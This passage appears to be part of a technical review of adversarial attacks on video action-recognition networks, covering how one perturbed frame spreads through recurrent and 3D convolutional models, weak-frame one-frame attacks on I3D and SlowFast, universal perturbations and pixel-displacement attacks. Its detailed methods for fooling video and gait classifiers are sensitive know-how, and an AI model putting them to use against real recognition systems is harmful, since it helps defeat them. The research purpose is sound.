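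The Jacobian product describes only small changes. Pascanu and colleagues also treated RNNs as systems that settle into one of several stable states. After a small disturbance, the network still settles into the state it was heading for, but a disturbance that pushes it across the boundary between states can make it settle into a different one. One strongly altered frame might therefore have a lasting effect even in a network where small changes fade. Wei and colleagues report labels and perturbation sizes but not hidden states, so their experiments cannot distinguish this effect from slow fading.

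### What happens to the unaltered frames

The clearest evidence that a perturbation spreads between frames comes from the labels the network assigns to individual frames before averaging them. When a frame's pixels are unchanged, its label can change only if the network has a recurrent layer, whose hidden state carries information between frames. Without one, the output for a frame depends only on that frame.

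Wei and colleagues plotted these labels for four UCF101 videos, including one in which the attack makes the network classify a bench press as lunges. In their first attack, the ℓ2,1 penalty determined which frames were altered. The perturbation fell almost to zero towards the end of each clip, but the network still mislabelled the last frames. The faint perturbation that remained might have been enough to change those labels directly. They then repeated the attack on the same videos with a mask that allowed changes only in the first eight frames, and the network still mislabelled later, unaltered frames.

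In one of the four masked examples, the effect of the change lasted through 28 unaltered frames before the last four frames got their correct labels back. In the one-value network, only about 5% of a change would remain after 28 steps. Either a change fades more slowly in the real network, or the change in the first eight frames was large compared with the evidence in the later ones.

The masked examples show that propagation happens, but Wei and colleagues do not report what share of unaltered frames the network mislabels across the test set. They also take the fact that the perturbation shrinks along the clip as a sign of propagation. This is reasonable, since early frames have more influence only if the network passes their effect on. A plot for a network without a recurrent layer, where the perturbation should not shrink, would have been a useful control.

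### Propagation through 3D convolutions

The output of a 3D convolution still has a time dimension, as Tran and colleagues point out, so the next layer can spread a change further. With filters that span three frames and move one frame at a time, altering one frame changes three positions in the first layer's output: the frame's own and one on either side. The change reaches five positions after the second layer and seven after the third.

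The same count in reverse gives the temporal receptive field. For L layers, where layer l has a filter spanning k<sub>l</sub> positions and moves s<sub>l</sub> positions at a time (its stride), it is

$$R = 1 + \sum_{l=1}^{L} (k_l - 1)\prod_{i=1}^{l-1} s_i$$

Three temporal convolution layers with kernel size 3 and stride 1 have a receptive field of 1 + 2 + 2 + 2 = 7 frames. *Dead Pixel Test Using Effective Receptive Field* (2021) gives the same example for still images, where three 3×3 layers cover a 7×7 square.

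Strides make the receptive field grow much faster. Strafforello, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Video BagNet*, give 217 frames for 3D ResNet-50, a common 50-layer network, and list its filter sizes and output lengths. The formula produces the same figure:

| Part of the network | Filters that span several positions | Spacing between positions, in input frames | Frames added |
|---|---|---|---|
| First convolution | one of 7 | 1 | 6 |
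| Max pooling | one of 3 | 1 | 2 |
| Stage 2 | three of 3 | 2 | 12 |
| Stage 3 | four of 3 | 2 for the first, then 4 | 28 |
| Stage 4 | six of 3 | 4 for the first, then 8 | 88 |
| Stage 5 | three of 3 | 8 for the first, then 16 | 80 |

These add up to 216, plus the one starting frame. In a 64-frame clip, the last layer's values can in principle depend on any frame. (Strides can also give some frames more influence than others.)

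However, the receptive field shows only which frames can have an effect, not how large it is. Luo, Li and colleagues (2017), in *Understanding the Effective Receptive Field in Deep Convolutional Neural Networks*, worked out the size of the effect for stacks of simple filters. Suppose that each of the three layers replaces every value with the average of itself and its two neighbours. The altered frame's effect on a position is then proportional to the number of paths that connect them. Counting the paths gives the weights

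$$\tfrac{1}{27}\,(1,\ 3,\ 6,\ 7,\ 6,\ 3,\ 1)$$

The changed frame's own position gets 26% of the change, and the positions three steps away get about 4% each. Luo and colleagues showed that the weights approach a bell curve as the number of layers n grows. The curve's width grows with √n and the receptive field grows with n, so the share of the field that has a noticeable effect shrinks. They studied images, but the calculation is the same along the time axis.

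The seven weights add up to 1, so if the network then averages over 40 positions, the altered frame contributes 1/40 of the result, the same as it would without convolutions across time. Spreading the change over seven positions doesn't help the attacker, because each position receives only a fraction of it. Learned filters have both positive and negative weights and can amplify a change, so 1/40 is a baseline for comparison, not an estimate for any real network.

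In the recurrent example, frame 1 has only 3.2% of the total influence on the sum of the states, compared with 2.5% if every frame counted equally. Dividing its effect of 9.85 by 40 gives about ¼, but this overstates its share because the recurrence amplifies the other frames too, and the effects of all 40 frames add up to about 311. Even if the network never forgot anything (0.9 replaced by 1), frame 1 would have 4.9%. In this linear model, memory at most doubles the weight of the first frame. Most of the added weight comes from the last frames, and the final one is left with 0.3%.

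In a recurrent network, a change to one frame can affect the state at that frame and all later states, with no fixed limit on distance. In a 3D convolutional network, the change can affect features at both earlier and later positions, but only within the receptive field. Altering the last frame of a clip can therefore change a convolutional network's features at earlier positions, but not a recurrent network's earlier states.

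The averaging model can be wrong about frames at the edge of a clip. In the three-layer example, with zeros added beyond the clip's ends, a change to the first frame reaches four positions with weights that total 13/27, about half the total for a middle frame. The model therefore predicts that attacks on edge frames are the least effective. Hwang and colleagues found the opposite in ir-CSN, where fooling rates rose near both ends. They suspect that the zeros make a perturbation next to them stand out.

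### How far information travels in trained networks

Later work measured how far the effect of one frame spreads in networks trained on real videos. *Directional Temporal Modeling for Action Recognition* (2020) already described the features of 3D networks as local. In theory each feature covers the full clip, but in practice it describes a short stretch, and the averaging at the end discards the order of the stretches.

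Fan, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Temporal Relevance Analysis for Video Action Models*, tested this with I3D and with TAM, an image network with small added modules that mix neighbouring frames. These networks produce a prediction for each frame and average them. For each prediction, Fan and colleagues traced the score of the correct class back through the layers, dividing it at each layer among the inputs according to their contribution. They then found the shortest unbroken run of frames that accounted for 97.5% of the score. The table gives the average length of that run on Kinetics and on Something-Something V2, a dataset of people handling objects in which motion matters more:

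| Network | Frames read | Kinetics | Something-Something V2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| I3D | 8 | 5.5 | 6.5 |
| I3D | 16 | 6.6 | 8.2 |
| TAM | 8 | 4.2 | 6.0 |
| TAM | 16 | 4.9 | 7.3 |

Doubling the number of frames lengthened the run by about one or two frames, so each prediction used a smaller share of the clip. Extra layers added less than half a frame. Larger filters had a stronger effect. With 16 input frames, widening TAM's filters from three frames to seven lengthened the run from 8.0 to 13.4 frames without improving accuracy.

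Fan and colleagues checked these results by limiting each prediction to a window of frames and filling the rest of the clip with copies of the window's first and last frames. Accuracy stopped improving at a window of about eight frames on Kinetics and ten on Something-Something V2, even for networks with 32-frame inputs. They suspect that averaging the frame predictions at the end makes long-range connections unnecessary. To test this, they retrained 16-frame TAM networks to average fewer frame predictions, as few as one. The fewer predictions a network averaged, the wider the range of frames it used. So averaging, which dilutes a change in one frame, probably also makes the network less likely to spread that change across the clip.

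Strafforello and colleagues found much longer-range effects in a 3D ResNet-50 trained on artificial videos of a moving digit. Each video contained two movements in a fixed order, and the pair determined the class. When they swapped the order in half of the test videos, accuracy fell to about 66%, which is what a network would score if it got every unswapped video right and guessed among three classes on the rest. A variant with a receptive field of nine frames stayed above 98.5%. The ResNet-50 had evidently learned features that depended on the order of the movements, which lasted 16 to 64 frames each.

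The two findings are compatible. Fan and colleagues removed I3D's temporal pooling layers, while 3D ResNet-50 has temporal pooling and strides, which widen its receptive field. The artificial videos also made it easy for the network to use the order of movements. How far a change spreads therefore depends on both the training data and the network's design.

Neither study measured how far an adversarial change can spread through a clip. Fan and colleagues traced which frames support the right answer in an unaltered video. Their method counts only positive contributions, but an attacker can also use weak or negative connections. The theoretical receptive field is the only firm limit on how far a perturbation can spread.

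### Computing the attack on half the clip

Propagation also lets Wei and colleagues save time by computing the perturbation on a shortened clip. By default they use the first 20 of 40 frames, with a plain ℓ2 penalty, and then restore the remaining clean frames. This suits a forward-only network, because the first 20 hidden states are the same whether or not more frames follow. In a 3D network, restoring the clean frames would change the activations near the cut, so the attacker would have computed the perturbation on slightly wrong values.

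They used the method to compare four networks on UCF101: a vanilla RNN, an LSTM, a GRU, and a pooling network that averages the CNN's features instead of using a recurrent layer. Each column of the table is the network on which they computed the perturbation, and each row is the network on which they tested it. The values are fooling rates in percent.

| Tested on | Computed on pooling | Computed on vanilla RNN | Computed on GRU | Computed on LSTM |
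|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pooling | 87.3 | 71.0 | 66.7 | 76.8 |
| Vanilla RNN | 84.1 | 95.2 | 81.8 | 84.1 |
| GRU | 95.2 | 95.2 | 100 | 97.1 |
| LSTM | 96.8 | 95.2 | 92.4 | 100 |

Wei and colleagues conclude that memory makes a network easier to attack. Perturbations computed on the network under attack fooled the LSTM and GRU on 100% of videos, the vanilla RNN on 95.2% and the pooling network, which has no memory, on 87.3%. Perturbations computed on other networks also worked worst on the pooling network, fooling it on 66.7% to 76.8% of videos. The best support for their conclusion is that perturbations computed on the pooling network fooled the LSTM on 96.8% of videos, more often than they fooled the pooling network itself.

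The same column also weakens the claim that the attack depends on propagation. The optimiser computed that perturbation on the pooling network, which has no recurrent layer, but the perturbation worked nearly as well on the LSTM as one made for the LSTM. The pooling network differs from the others only in the recurrent layer, so much of the damage probably occurs in the image CNN, before the network combines the frames. Wei and colleagues do not say whether all four networks used the same CNN weights.

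Because the attack alters half the frames, it doesn't need much propagation. In a pooling network, the 20 altered frames make up 50% of the average. In the one-value recurrent network, memory raises the first 20 frames' share of the total influence to 61%, or 74% if the memory doesn't fade.

The shortened-video method also makes the comparison with the pooling network unfair. The attacker optimises against an average of 20 altered frames, which 20 clean frames then dilute by half. An attack that included the clean frames from the start might well fool the pooling network more often than 87.3%. Altering a single frame in the pooling network's input would be a more informative test, but Wei and colleagues do not report one. Small differences in the table deserve little weight because the networks' error rates on unaltered videos may differ.

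### Attacks on networks without memory

Gait recognition, which identifies people by the way they walk, offers a test closer to the missing one. He, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *Temporal Sparse Adversarial Attack on Sequence-based Gait Recognition*, attacked GaitSet, a network that treats a walking sequence as an unordered set of silhouettes. With no order, there is no forward propagation. They inserted altered silhouettes into 30-frame sequences:

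| Inserted frames | Fooling rate |
|---|---|
| 1 | 52.5% |
| 2 | 85.3% |
| 3 | 96.3% |
| 4 | 98.4% |
| 5 | 99.4% |

In He and colleagues' attack, changing one frame fooled the model about half the time, close to the 59.7% that Wei and colleagues report for one altered frame out of 40. The two attacks are not equivalent, though, because He and colleagues did not limit the size of the pixel changes. Their generator network drew new silhouettes that still look like a walking person, so each altered frame can differ a lot from its neighbours.

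The GaitSet study also included a control that Wei and colleagues lacked. Replacing frames with real silhouettes of other people, or with random ones from the generator, barely lowered GaitSet's accuracy, because the other frames outweigh an ordinary wrong frame. An optimised frame succeeds because the attacker searches for the input that moves the network's features furthest, and those features can move much further than they do for any natural frame. This fits with Goodfellow and colleagues' linear explanation, in which many tiny changes to the input add up to a large change in the output. A recurrent state can increase this effect but isn't necessary for it.

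He and colleagues also tested different positions for the altered frames, using SelfGait, a network that does learn from frame order. They inserted four frames into sequences of 30. Accuracy on people walking normally fell from 91.1% to 17.7% with the frames at the start and to 19.8% with them at the end. Positions in between gave similar results. The advantage that Wei and colleagues' attack gained from early frames therefore does not extend to every network that uses frame order.

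The effect of one altered frame depends partly on where the model averages over frames. GaitGAN averages the silhouettes pixel by pixel into a single template before any neural network processes them, so altering one frame out of 40 can shift each pixel of the template by at most a fortieth of its range. He and colleagues tested GaitGAN on adversarial sequences computed against GaitSet, and its accuracy fell only from 52.2% to 49.1%. They credit the averaging, which is plausible, but they did not compute an attack on GaitGAN itself. Wei and colleagues' pooling network averages after the CNN, by which point the altered frame's features may have changed a lot.

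An attack can also place its altered frames at the end of a clip, where they cannot change any earlier recurrent state. *Appending Adversarial Frames for Universal Video Attack* (2019) describes perturbing only dummy frames added to a video, such as a black screen with the words "thanks for watching", against six networks that include a CNN with an LSTM. The added frames can affect the label only through their own outputs, so the attack should work best when the network takes its label from the last frame.

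Hwang and colleagues ran Wei and colleagues' attack on three 3D networks that have no recurrent state. It fooled I3D on 81% of videos, SlowFast on 72% and ir-CSN on 68%. Hwang and colleagues argue that it does worse than their own attack on these networks because it exploits the way an LSTM passes information forward. It still fooled each network on most videos, so it can succeed without a recurrent state, although they do not say how many frames they let it alter.

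## Why some frames are weaker than others: the one-frame attack

An attacker has reason to alter the start of a clip when the network is recurrent, because it carries changes forward. 3D networks pass changes both forward and backward in time, so it is less obvious which frame to alter. To find out, Hwang and colleagues altered one frame at a time in 32-frame clips and recorded how often the label changed. In two of the three networks they tested, the fooling rate was far higher at every fourth frame than at the frames in between. They traced these weak frames to the way each network samples the clip over time, then built an attack that alters only the weakest one. They released the paper in 2020 and presented it at ICCV in 2021.

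### Fooling rate by position

Hwang and colleagues tested the attack on 4,000 Kinetics-400 videos, ten from each class. They attacked pretrained versions of I3D, SlowFast and ir-CSN from MMAction2, an open-source library of video models. All three networks take 32 frames as input. I3D and SlowFast have 50 layers, and ir-CSN has 152.

At each position, Hwang and colleagues ran the iterated gradient-sign method on that frame alone. They used 30 steps of ε/30, which add up to exactly ε, so a pixel value reaches the limit only if its gradient keeps the same sign in every step. They also tried 50 and 100 steps and found that 30 were enough. Even with 30 steps, attacking 32 positions in 4,000 videos takes 3.84 million gradient computations for each network and budget.

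| Network | Weak frames | Weakest frame |
|---|---|---|
| I3D | 3, 7, 11, 15, 19, 23, 27, 31 | 31 |
| SlowFast | 1, 5, 9, 13, 17, 21, 25, 29 | 29 |
| ir-CSN | All 32, with fairly small differences | 1 |

The pattern was the same at all four budgets (ε = 2, 4, 8 and 16).

### I3D: uneven weights and skipped windows

I3D's first convolution uses a five-frame filter that moves two frames at a time. MMAction2's implementation (*Source code for mmaction.models.backbones.resnet3d*) pads the clip with two frames of zeros at each end. The first window covers two padding frames and frames 1 to 3, the second covers frames 1 to 5, the third covers frames 3 to 7, and so on, for 16 windows in all.

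The next max-pooling layer has a temporal kernel of 1 and a temporal stride of 2, so it keeps the output of every other window, starting with the first. Eight windows remain, and the m-th covers frames 4m − 5 to 4m − 1. The column headings below give the average size of the filter's weights at each position, which Hwang and colleagues measured.

| Kept window | 1st position (0.01) | 2nd (0.01) | 3rd (0.02) | 4th (0.03) | 5th (0.10) |
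|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | blank | blank | 1 | 2 | **3** |
| 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | **7** |
| 3 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 | **11** |
| … | … | … | … | … | … |
| 8 | 27 | 28 | 29 | 30 | **31** |

The fifth position has 0.10 of the total weight of 0.17, or 59%. Frames 3, 7, 11 and so on up to 31 fall there, and these are exactly the weak frames in the experiment.

In Goodfellow and colleagues' linear model, where the output shift grows with the size of the weights, changing frame 31 by 2 can shift a window's output as much as changing frame 30 by about 7, or frame 28 by 20. Later layers may increase or decrease these ratios, but they receive only the first layer's output.

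Neighbouring kept windows also overlap by one frame. Frame 3 is the last frame of the first window and the first of the second, and every other weak frame up to 27 is shared in the same way. Even with equal weights, these frames would count twice and the rest once. But frame 31 is the weakest of all and belongs to only one kept window, so the overlap can't explain the pattern without the uneven weights.

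Hwang and colleagues write that max pooling strengthens the imbalance. With a temporal kernel of 1, however, the pooling layer takes maxima only over neighbouring pixels within each time step, then drops every second output along the time axis. If it kept every output, the fifth position would fall on every odd frame from 3 to 31, and the weak frames would be twice as common.

The arithmetic also implies, though the paper doesn't mention it, that no kept window covers frame 32. The gradient with respect to that frame is therefore exactly zero, and an attacker could replace the whole frame without changing the output.

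The imbalance in the weights comes from training, since an inflated filter starts out with the same weights in all five time slices. Hwang and colleagues do not explain why training then gave the last slice the largest weights. Nothing obvious in the design explains it either, so another I3D trained the same way might end up with different weak frames. If the third slice had the largest weights, for example, the weak frames would be 1, 5, 9 and so on up to 29.

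Hwang and colleagues cite *Non-local Neural Networks* (2017) for this version of I3D, but that paper also specifies a different pooling layer. The kernel in that layer spans three windows and moves two at a time, so it drops none. An attacker who worked out the weak frames from the published design would be wrong about the network in the library.

### SlowFast: frames that both pathways read

SlowFast's eight weak frames are exactly the ones that both pathways read, since the Slow pathway takes every fourth frame, starting with frame 1.

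A change to frame 5 alters one of the eight frames that Slow reads. A change to frame 6 enters only through Fast, which reads 32 frames and has an eighth as many channels as Slow. In Feichtenhofer and colleagues' main example, Slow supplies 2,048 of the 2,304 numbers that reach the final classifier. The change to frame 6 can still affect Slow through the lateral connections, but these carry only Fast's features, which have far fewer channels.

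Fast's first filter also spans five frames, but it moves one frame at a time, and no later layer in that pathway skips outputs. Every frame except those at the edges of the clip therefore passes through all five positions of the filter, so uneven weights would not make some of these frames weaker than others. Hwang and colleagues say Fast doesn't show I3D's pattern because of this stride of 1.

The weak positions depend on how the software picks Slow's frames. MMAction2's *Source code for mmaction.models.backbones.resnet3d_slowfast* resamples the clip at regular intervals, which gives frames 1, 5, 9 and so on. The usage example on PyTorch's *SlowFast* page, for a release by the Facebook group that designed the network, instead spreads eight positions evenly from the first frame to the last and rounds down:

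| Software | Frames that Slow reads |
|---|---|
| MMAction2 | 1, 5, 9, 13, 17, 21, 25, 29 |
| Facebook's release | 1, 5, 9, 14, 18, 23, 27, 32 |

Only frames 1, 5 and 9 are in both lists. If the explanation is right, frame 29, the weakest in the experiment, would be an ordinary frame in Facebook's version, and frame 32 would be a weak one. I know of no test of this, though one would be easy to run.

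### ir-CSN: no early skipping

Tran and colleagues describe a design with no temporal stride in its first convolution or first pooling layer. It halves the number of time steps at three later stages. By the first of these, a change in one frame has passed through four layers with filters three frames wide. The change can therefore reach up to nine time steps, so a layer with a temporal stride of two can't skip it entirely.

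As the explanation predicts, ir-CSN's fooling rates vary little from frame to frame, apart from the rise near both ends. At ε = 16, attacking even the least sensitive frame fooled the network on 75.4% of videos, so an attacker who knows nothing about its layers can do well by picking a frame at random. The same attacker would usually miss I3D's weak frames, since only one frame in four is weak.

The three designs can be compared by how many frames strongly affect their output. I3D takes 32 frames as input, but its weights and skipped windows make it behave more like a network that reads eight. SlowFast's larger pathway reads eight, and ir-CSN uses all 32 about equally. One altered frame is therefore roughly an eighth of the effective input for I3D and SlowFast but a thirty-second for ir-CSN, which would explain why ir-CSN's weakest frame is harder to exploit at small budgets.

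### How far the explanation goes

Getting all eight positions right in two different networks is good evidence, since it is very unlikely to happen by chance. But Hwang and colleagues tested only one trained copy of each network, and they did not change a network's design to see whether the weak frames moved. The obvious test would be to attack an I3D without the skipping. This would be a realistic target, because *Deep Analysis of CNN Based Spatio Temporal Representations for Action Recognition* (2021) found that I3D performs on par with state-of-the-art networks when its temporal pooling is off.

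The comparison with ir-CSN is less controlled than the other two because ir-CSN differs in more than its strides. It has three times as many layers as the other models and keeps its channels separate in the 3×3×3 convolutions. Any of these differences could affect how evenly it responds to the 32 frames.

The explanation also doesn't account for differences among the weak frames. In both I3D and SlowFast, the weakest frame is the last of the eight. Weights and pathways can't be the reason, because they treat all eight nearly the same, and in I3D they slightly favour the earlier ones. Hwang and colleagues suspect that in ir-CSN the zeros beyond the clip's edge make a nearby perturbation stand out, and the same might be true here. But then attacking the first weak frame should work about as well as attacking the last, and they don't discuss whether it does.

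### Finding weak frames with random noise

An attacker can find the weak frames without access to the network's internals. Hwang and colleagues also added uniform random noise to one frame at a time, changing each pixel value by up to 64 in either direction. The noise fooled the networks on at most about 12% of videos, even at the most effective positions, but the weakest frames were the same as in the gradient attack.

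The low rate is what the linear model would predict, although the noise is far stronger than any of the gradient perturbations. Take a frame of n = 150,528 pixel values (224 × 224 × 3) and weights that all have size m. An attack with ε = 2 that matches the sign of every weight shifts the output by

$$2 \times m \times 150{,}528 \approx 301{,}000\,m$$

Random changes mostly cancel out. The standard deviation of uniform noise between −64 and 64 is 64/√3, so the typical shift is

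$$\frac{64}{\sqrt{3}} \times m \times \sqrt{150{,}528} \approx 14{,}300\,m$$

The gradient attack's shift is 21 times larger than the shift from noise, with 1/32 of the maximum change per pixel. Noise still shows which frames are weak because it passes through the same uneven weights and the same pathways as an optimised perturbation, though it uses them inefficiently.

The paper is vague about whether the 4,000 videos include ones that the networks mislabel even without an attack. MMAction2's *Action Recognition Models* lists a comparable 32-frame I3D that labels 72.68% of Kinetics-400 videos correctly. If the rest counted as fooled, no fooling rate for I3D could be much below 27%. The rates for noise are 12% or less, so Hwang and colleagues probably left those videos out, which fits their definition of the attack.

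They report that 100 randomly chosen clips were enough to find the weakest frames. That takes 3,200 runs of the network and no gradients, so someone who can only submit clips and see the labels could do this part of the attack. With 100 clips, an estimate of a true 12% rate has a standard error of about 3 percentage points, so I trust the probe more to separate the eight weak frames from the others than to rank those eight.

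### Moving a perturbation to another frame

To test how much a perturbation depends on its position, Hwang and colleagues computed one for each frame and added it to each of the other frames. In I3D and SlowFast, perturbations computed for one weak frame also worked well on other weak frames. For other pairs of frames, they worked less well but still better than random noise. Hwang and colleagues conclude that the perturbations for weak frames share features.

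For I3D, the table of windows suggests a reason. All the weak frames fall on the fifth position of a kept window, and a convolution applies the same weights at every time step. If the attacker moves a perturbation from frame 3 to frame 7, the same part of the same filter processes it, and the response appears one step later in the next layer. Averaging over time at the end then removes most of the remaining difference. The clip's content also changes between the two frames, but often not by much.

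Perturbations also transferred fairly often between adjacent frames in I3D and ir-CSN, but not in SlowFast. Hwang and colleagues attribute the difference to SlowFast's Slow pathway, which skips the frames next to each one it reads. In I3D, adjacent frames fall on adjacent slices of the filter. All five slices started as copies of one image filter, so they may still be similar enough for a perturbation made for one to work on the next.

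Because the attack depends on the altered frame's position, shuffling the frames before the network processes them may defend against it. In a randomly shuffled clip, an altered frame has a one-in-four chance of landing on one of I3D's eight weak positions. In a later paper with the same lead author, *Temporal Shuffling for Defending Deep Action Recognition Models against Adversarial Attacks*, Hwang, Zhang and colleagues (2021) found that shuffling easily neutralises perturbations while the networks keep most of their accuracy.

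### Attacking only the weakest frame

The one-frame attack itself is the last step. The attacker runs the 30 gradient-sign steps on frame 31 for I3D, frame 29 for SlowFast or frame 1 for ir-CSN, and leaves the rest of the clip as it was. These are the shares of videos that it fooled:

| Budget ε | I3D | SlowFast | ir-CSN |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 83% | 73% | 60% |
| 4 | 95% | 90% | 79% |
| 8 | 99% | 96% | 91% |
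| 16 | 100% | 98% | 97% |

Changing the pixel values of one frame in 32 by at most 2 out of 255 is enough to make the networks mislabel most videos. This smallest budget does about as well overall as the ℓ2,1 attack did when Hwang and colleagues re-ran it on the same networks. At ε = 16, the attack almost never fails, and viewers rarely noticed the change in a playing video.

Wei and colleagues' lower figure of 59.7% for one altered frame is not directly comparable, because they attacked a recurrent network on a different dataset, altered a frame at a fixed position, and penalized the perturbation's size instead of capping it. Comparing weak and ordinary frames of the same network isolates the effect of frame position. For ir-CSN at ε = 16, attacking the best frame instead of the worst raises the fooling rate from 75.4% to 97%. The plots show a much larger gap for I3D and SlowFast.

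All the attacks in the table are untargeted, and the paper reports no results for forcing a particular label. Each attack also alters only a single clip, but the label of a full video usually depends on several. For example, the I3D prediction in *Non-local Neural Networks* is an average over ten clips, each made of every second frame from 64 consecutive frames. One altered frame might appear in one of those clips, or in none if it falls between the sampled frames.

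### One perturbation for every video

Hwang and colleagues also computed a universal one-frame perturbation. They replaced the gradient for one video with an average over K videos:

$$G = \frac{g_1 + g_2 + \dots + g_K}{K}, \qquad g_k = \sum_{i\in F}\nabla_{X_k(i)} J(X_k, y_k)$$

Here g<sub>k</sub> is the gradient for video k, and F is the set of frame positions that contribute to it. In the simplest version, F contains only the weakest frame. With K = 1,500, a budget of ε = 32 and 100 steps, the resulting perturbation fooled each of the three networks on more than 80% of 1,000 new videos.

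Summing over all eight weak frames worked better for I3D and SlowFast. With 500 or 1,000 videos, the fooling rate was above 90% for both networks at all three budgets (32, 48 and 64), and 200 videos were enough at the two larger budgets. This makes sense if a perturbation transfers between weak frames. Each video then supplies eight examples, so 200 videos yield 1,600 gradients, about as many as 1,500 videos yield with one frame each. The extra gradients take almost no additional computation, since one backward pass through the network computes them for all frames at once.

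These budgets make the perturbation easier to see. They are two to four times the largest one in the viewing test, and ε = 32 is an eighth of the full range of a pixel value. It is not yet known how noticeable such a frame is at normal speed. Because I3D's and SlowFast's weak frames recur every four frames, four copies of the perturbation in suitable positions are enough for one of them to land on a weak frame. Hwang and colleagues used this to build a version for attackers who don't know where the network's clip begins.

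## Searching for the key frame and moving pixels instead of adding noise

Hwang and colleagues found the weakest frame position by attacking each one in turn, then altered that position in every video. In *Sparse Adversarial Video Attacks with Spatial Transformations*, Mu, Ruan and colleagues (2021) instead search for a separate key frame in each video, trying only some of the frames. Their attack, DeepSAVA, shifts pixels by small distances as well as changing their colours. It fooled an I3D network on 99.89% of videos by altering one frame in 40.

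### Ways of choosing frames

An attacker can represent a choice of frames as a binary mask M, as Wei and colleagues did. Pixel values can change by small amounts, so the attacker can use their gradients to predict how a change will affect the loss. The mask has no such gradient because each frame is either included or excluded. The attacker also has to optimise a perturbation for a mask to find out how good it is. A 40-frame clip has 40 possible masks with one frame, 91,390 with four and about 77 million with eight.

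The rules that need the least computation choose frames without using the network's responses. Altering the first frames suits a recurrent network. Mu and colleagues describe the 2018 attack by Wei and colleagues as altering random frames, but its published fooling rates come from altering the first frames. Altering random frames works on ir-CSN but usually misses I3D's weak positions. Choosing the frames with the most motion, as FMM-Attack does, may pick out important content, but it can't detect weak positions caused by a network's strides and filter weights, because those positions don't depend on the video.

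Of the rules that use the network, ranking frames by gradient size takes the least computation. One backward pass gives the loss gradient g<sub>t</sub> for every frame t. For small changes, altering each value in frame t by up to ε can raise the loss by about ε‖g<sub>t</sub>‖<sub>1</sub>, so the attacker picks the frame where ‖g<sub>t</sub>‖<sub>1</sub> is largest. The ℓ2,1 penalty selects frames in much the same way, but with the gradient's ℓ2 norm. Because the gradient is computed on the clean video, the ranking may change as the perturbation grows.

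Attacking each candidate frame and comparing the results avoids this problem. *Heuristic Black-box Adversarial Attacks on Video Recognition Models* (Wei, Chen and colleagues, 2019) describes a method for attackers without gradients. It starts from a video of a different action and puts back one frame of the original at a time. The more confident the network remains in the wrong label, the less that frame matters, and the attack drops the least important frames first. *TenAd* (2025) criticizes this method for ranking frames individually without comparing whole subsets, which matters if two altered frames reinforce or cancel each other.

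Some attacks use reinforcement learning to train an agent that chooses the key frames. *Sparse Black-box Video Attack with Reinforcement Learning* (2020) argues that the best frames depend on the attacked model's responses as well as on the video, so it trains the selection and the attack together. In *Reinforcement Learning Based Sparse Black-box Adversarial Attack on Video Recognition Models*, the agent removes the perturbation from one frame per step. In an untargeted attack, an episode ends when the model classifies the video correctly again, which marks the last frame picked as a key frame, or when the agent picks a frame it has already picked. *Robustness Evaluation for Video Models with Reinforcement Learning* (2025) uses one agent to choose frames and another to choose regions within them. It criticises an earlier design for wasting queries to the model by updating its agent only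 after successful attacks.

### Moving pixels

DeepSAVA gives every pixel in the chosen frame a displacement (Δh, Δv) and a colour change N. The new colour at position (h, v) is

$$\hat x(h,v) = x(h+\Delta h,\; v+\Delta v) + N(h,v)$$

The first term takes a colour from a nearby point in the original frame, and the second adds ordinary noise. The displacements Δh and Δv need not be whole pixels, because the attack blends the colours of neighbouring pixels when a point falls between them. This blending also makes the output change smoothly with Δh and Δv, so the attack can use gradients to choose the displacements.

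A tiny displacement can change pixel values a lot. For example, a row of four pixels might have two dark values and two bright ones: 10, 10, 200 and 200. If each pixel takes its colour from half a pixel to the right, and the next pixel is also 200, the row becomes 10, 105, 200 and 200. The edge has moved by only half a pixel, but one value has changed by 95, far more than the largest budget of 16 in Hwang and colleagues' main experiment.

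The chain rule shows where displacement is useful to an attacker. For a small horizontal shift,

$$\frac{\partial \ell}{\partial \Delta h} = \sum_{c}\frac{\partial \ell}{\partial \hat x_c}\,\frac{\partial x_c}{\partial h}$$

where ℓ is the loss and c runs over the three colour channels. The first factor is the gradient that a noise attack uses, and the second is how quickly the picture changes from one pixel to the next. In a patch of clear sky the second factor is close to zero, so moving pixels there does almost nothing, however sensitive the network is.

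*Assessment of the Robustness of Deep Neural Networks (DNNs)* (Mu, 2023) defines the critical frame as the one where the chosen combination of changes reduces the prediction loss most. The key frame therefore depends on the attack as well as on the video and the network, and the best frame for noise may not be the best frame for displacement. Mu and colleagues also argue that displacement survives video compression better than noise does.

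### Structural similarity as a penalty

The ℓ<sub>p</sub> norms count the half-pixel shift above as a large change. Mu and colleagues instead penalise the loss of structural similarity (SSIM), which compares small patches of two images by brightness, contrast and pattern:

$$\mathrm{SSIM}(x,\hat x) = \frac{2\mu_x\mu_{\hat x}+C_1}{\mu_x^2+\mu_{\hat x}^2+C_1}\cdot\frac{2\sigma_{x\hat x}+C_2}{\sigma_x^2+\sigma_{\hat x}^2+C_2}$$

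Here μ is a patch's mean, σ² its variance and σ<sub>xx̂</sub> the covariance of the two patches. The small constants C<sub>1</sub> and C<sub>2</sub> keep the denominator away from zero. Two identical patches score 1.

Changes of the same ℓ2 size can give very different SSIM values. In a patch with a mean brightness of 100, ignoring the constants in the SSIM formula, adding 10 to every pixel gives an SSIM of about 0.995 because the contrast and pattern stay the same. Randomly adding or subtracting 10 at each pixel gives about 0.67 if the patch is smooth, with a standard deviation of 10, but 0.98 if it is textured, with a standard deviation of 50. An SSIM penalty therefore pushes noise into textured areas, where viewers are less likely to see it.

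The evidence that SSIM tolerates small movements better than a norm does is thinner. In one example frame, noise alone gives an SSIM of 0.92 and a norm of 3.72. Adding a slight scaling leaves the SSIM at 0.92 but raises the norm to 4.12, while adding a slight rotation instead gives 0.91 and 4.01. The attack penalises 1 − SSIM, which rises from 0.08 to 0.09 for the rotated frame, a relative increase about as large as the norm's 8%.

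Mu and colleagues describe the SSIM of a whole video once as a sum over frames and once as an average over all pixels. The choice affects how strict an SSIM limit is. With an average over 40 frames, a limit of 0.96 would allow the single altered frame an SSIM as low as −0.6, which would require something like a photographic negative. A limit of 0.94, which they also use, would allow any change to that frame, because SSIM cannot fall below −1. Their example frames score about 0.92, so the limits probably apply to the altered frame's own score.

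### The search

The full objective is to find the mask M, displacement field U and noise N that minimise

$$\lambda\bigl(1-\mathrm{SSIM}(\hat X,X)\bigr) - \ell_{adv}\bigl(y,\,J(\hat X)\bigr)$$

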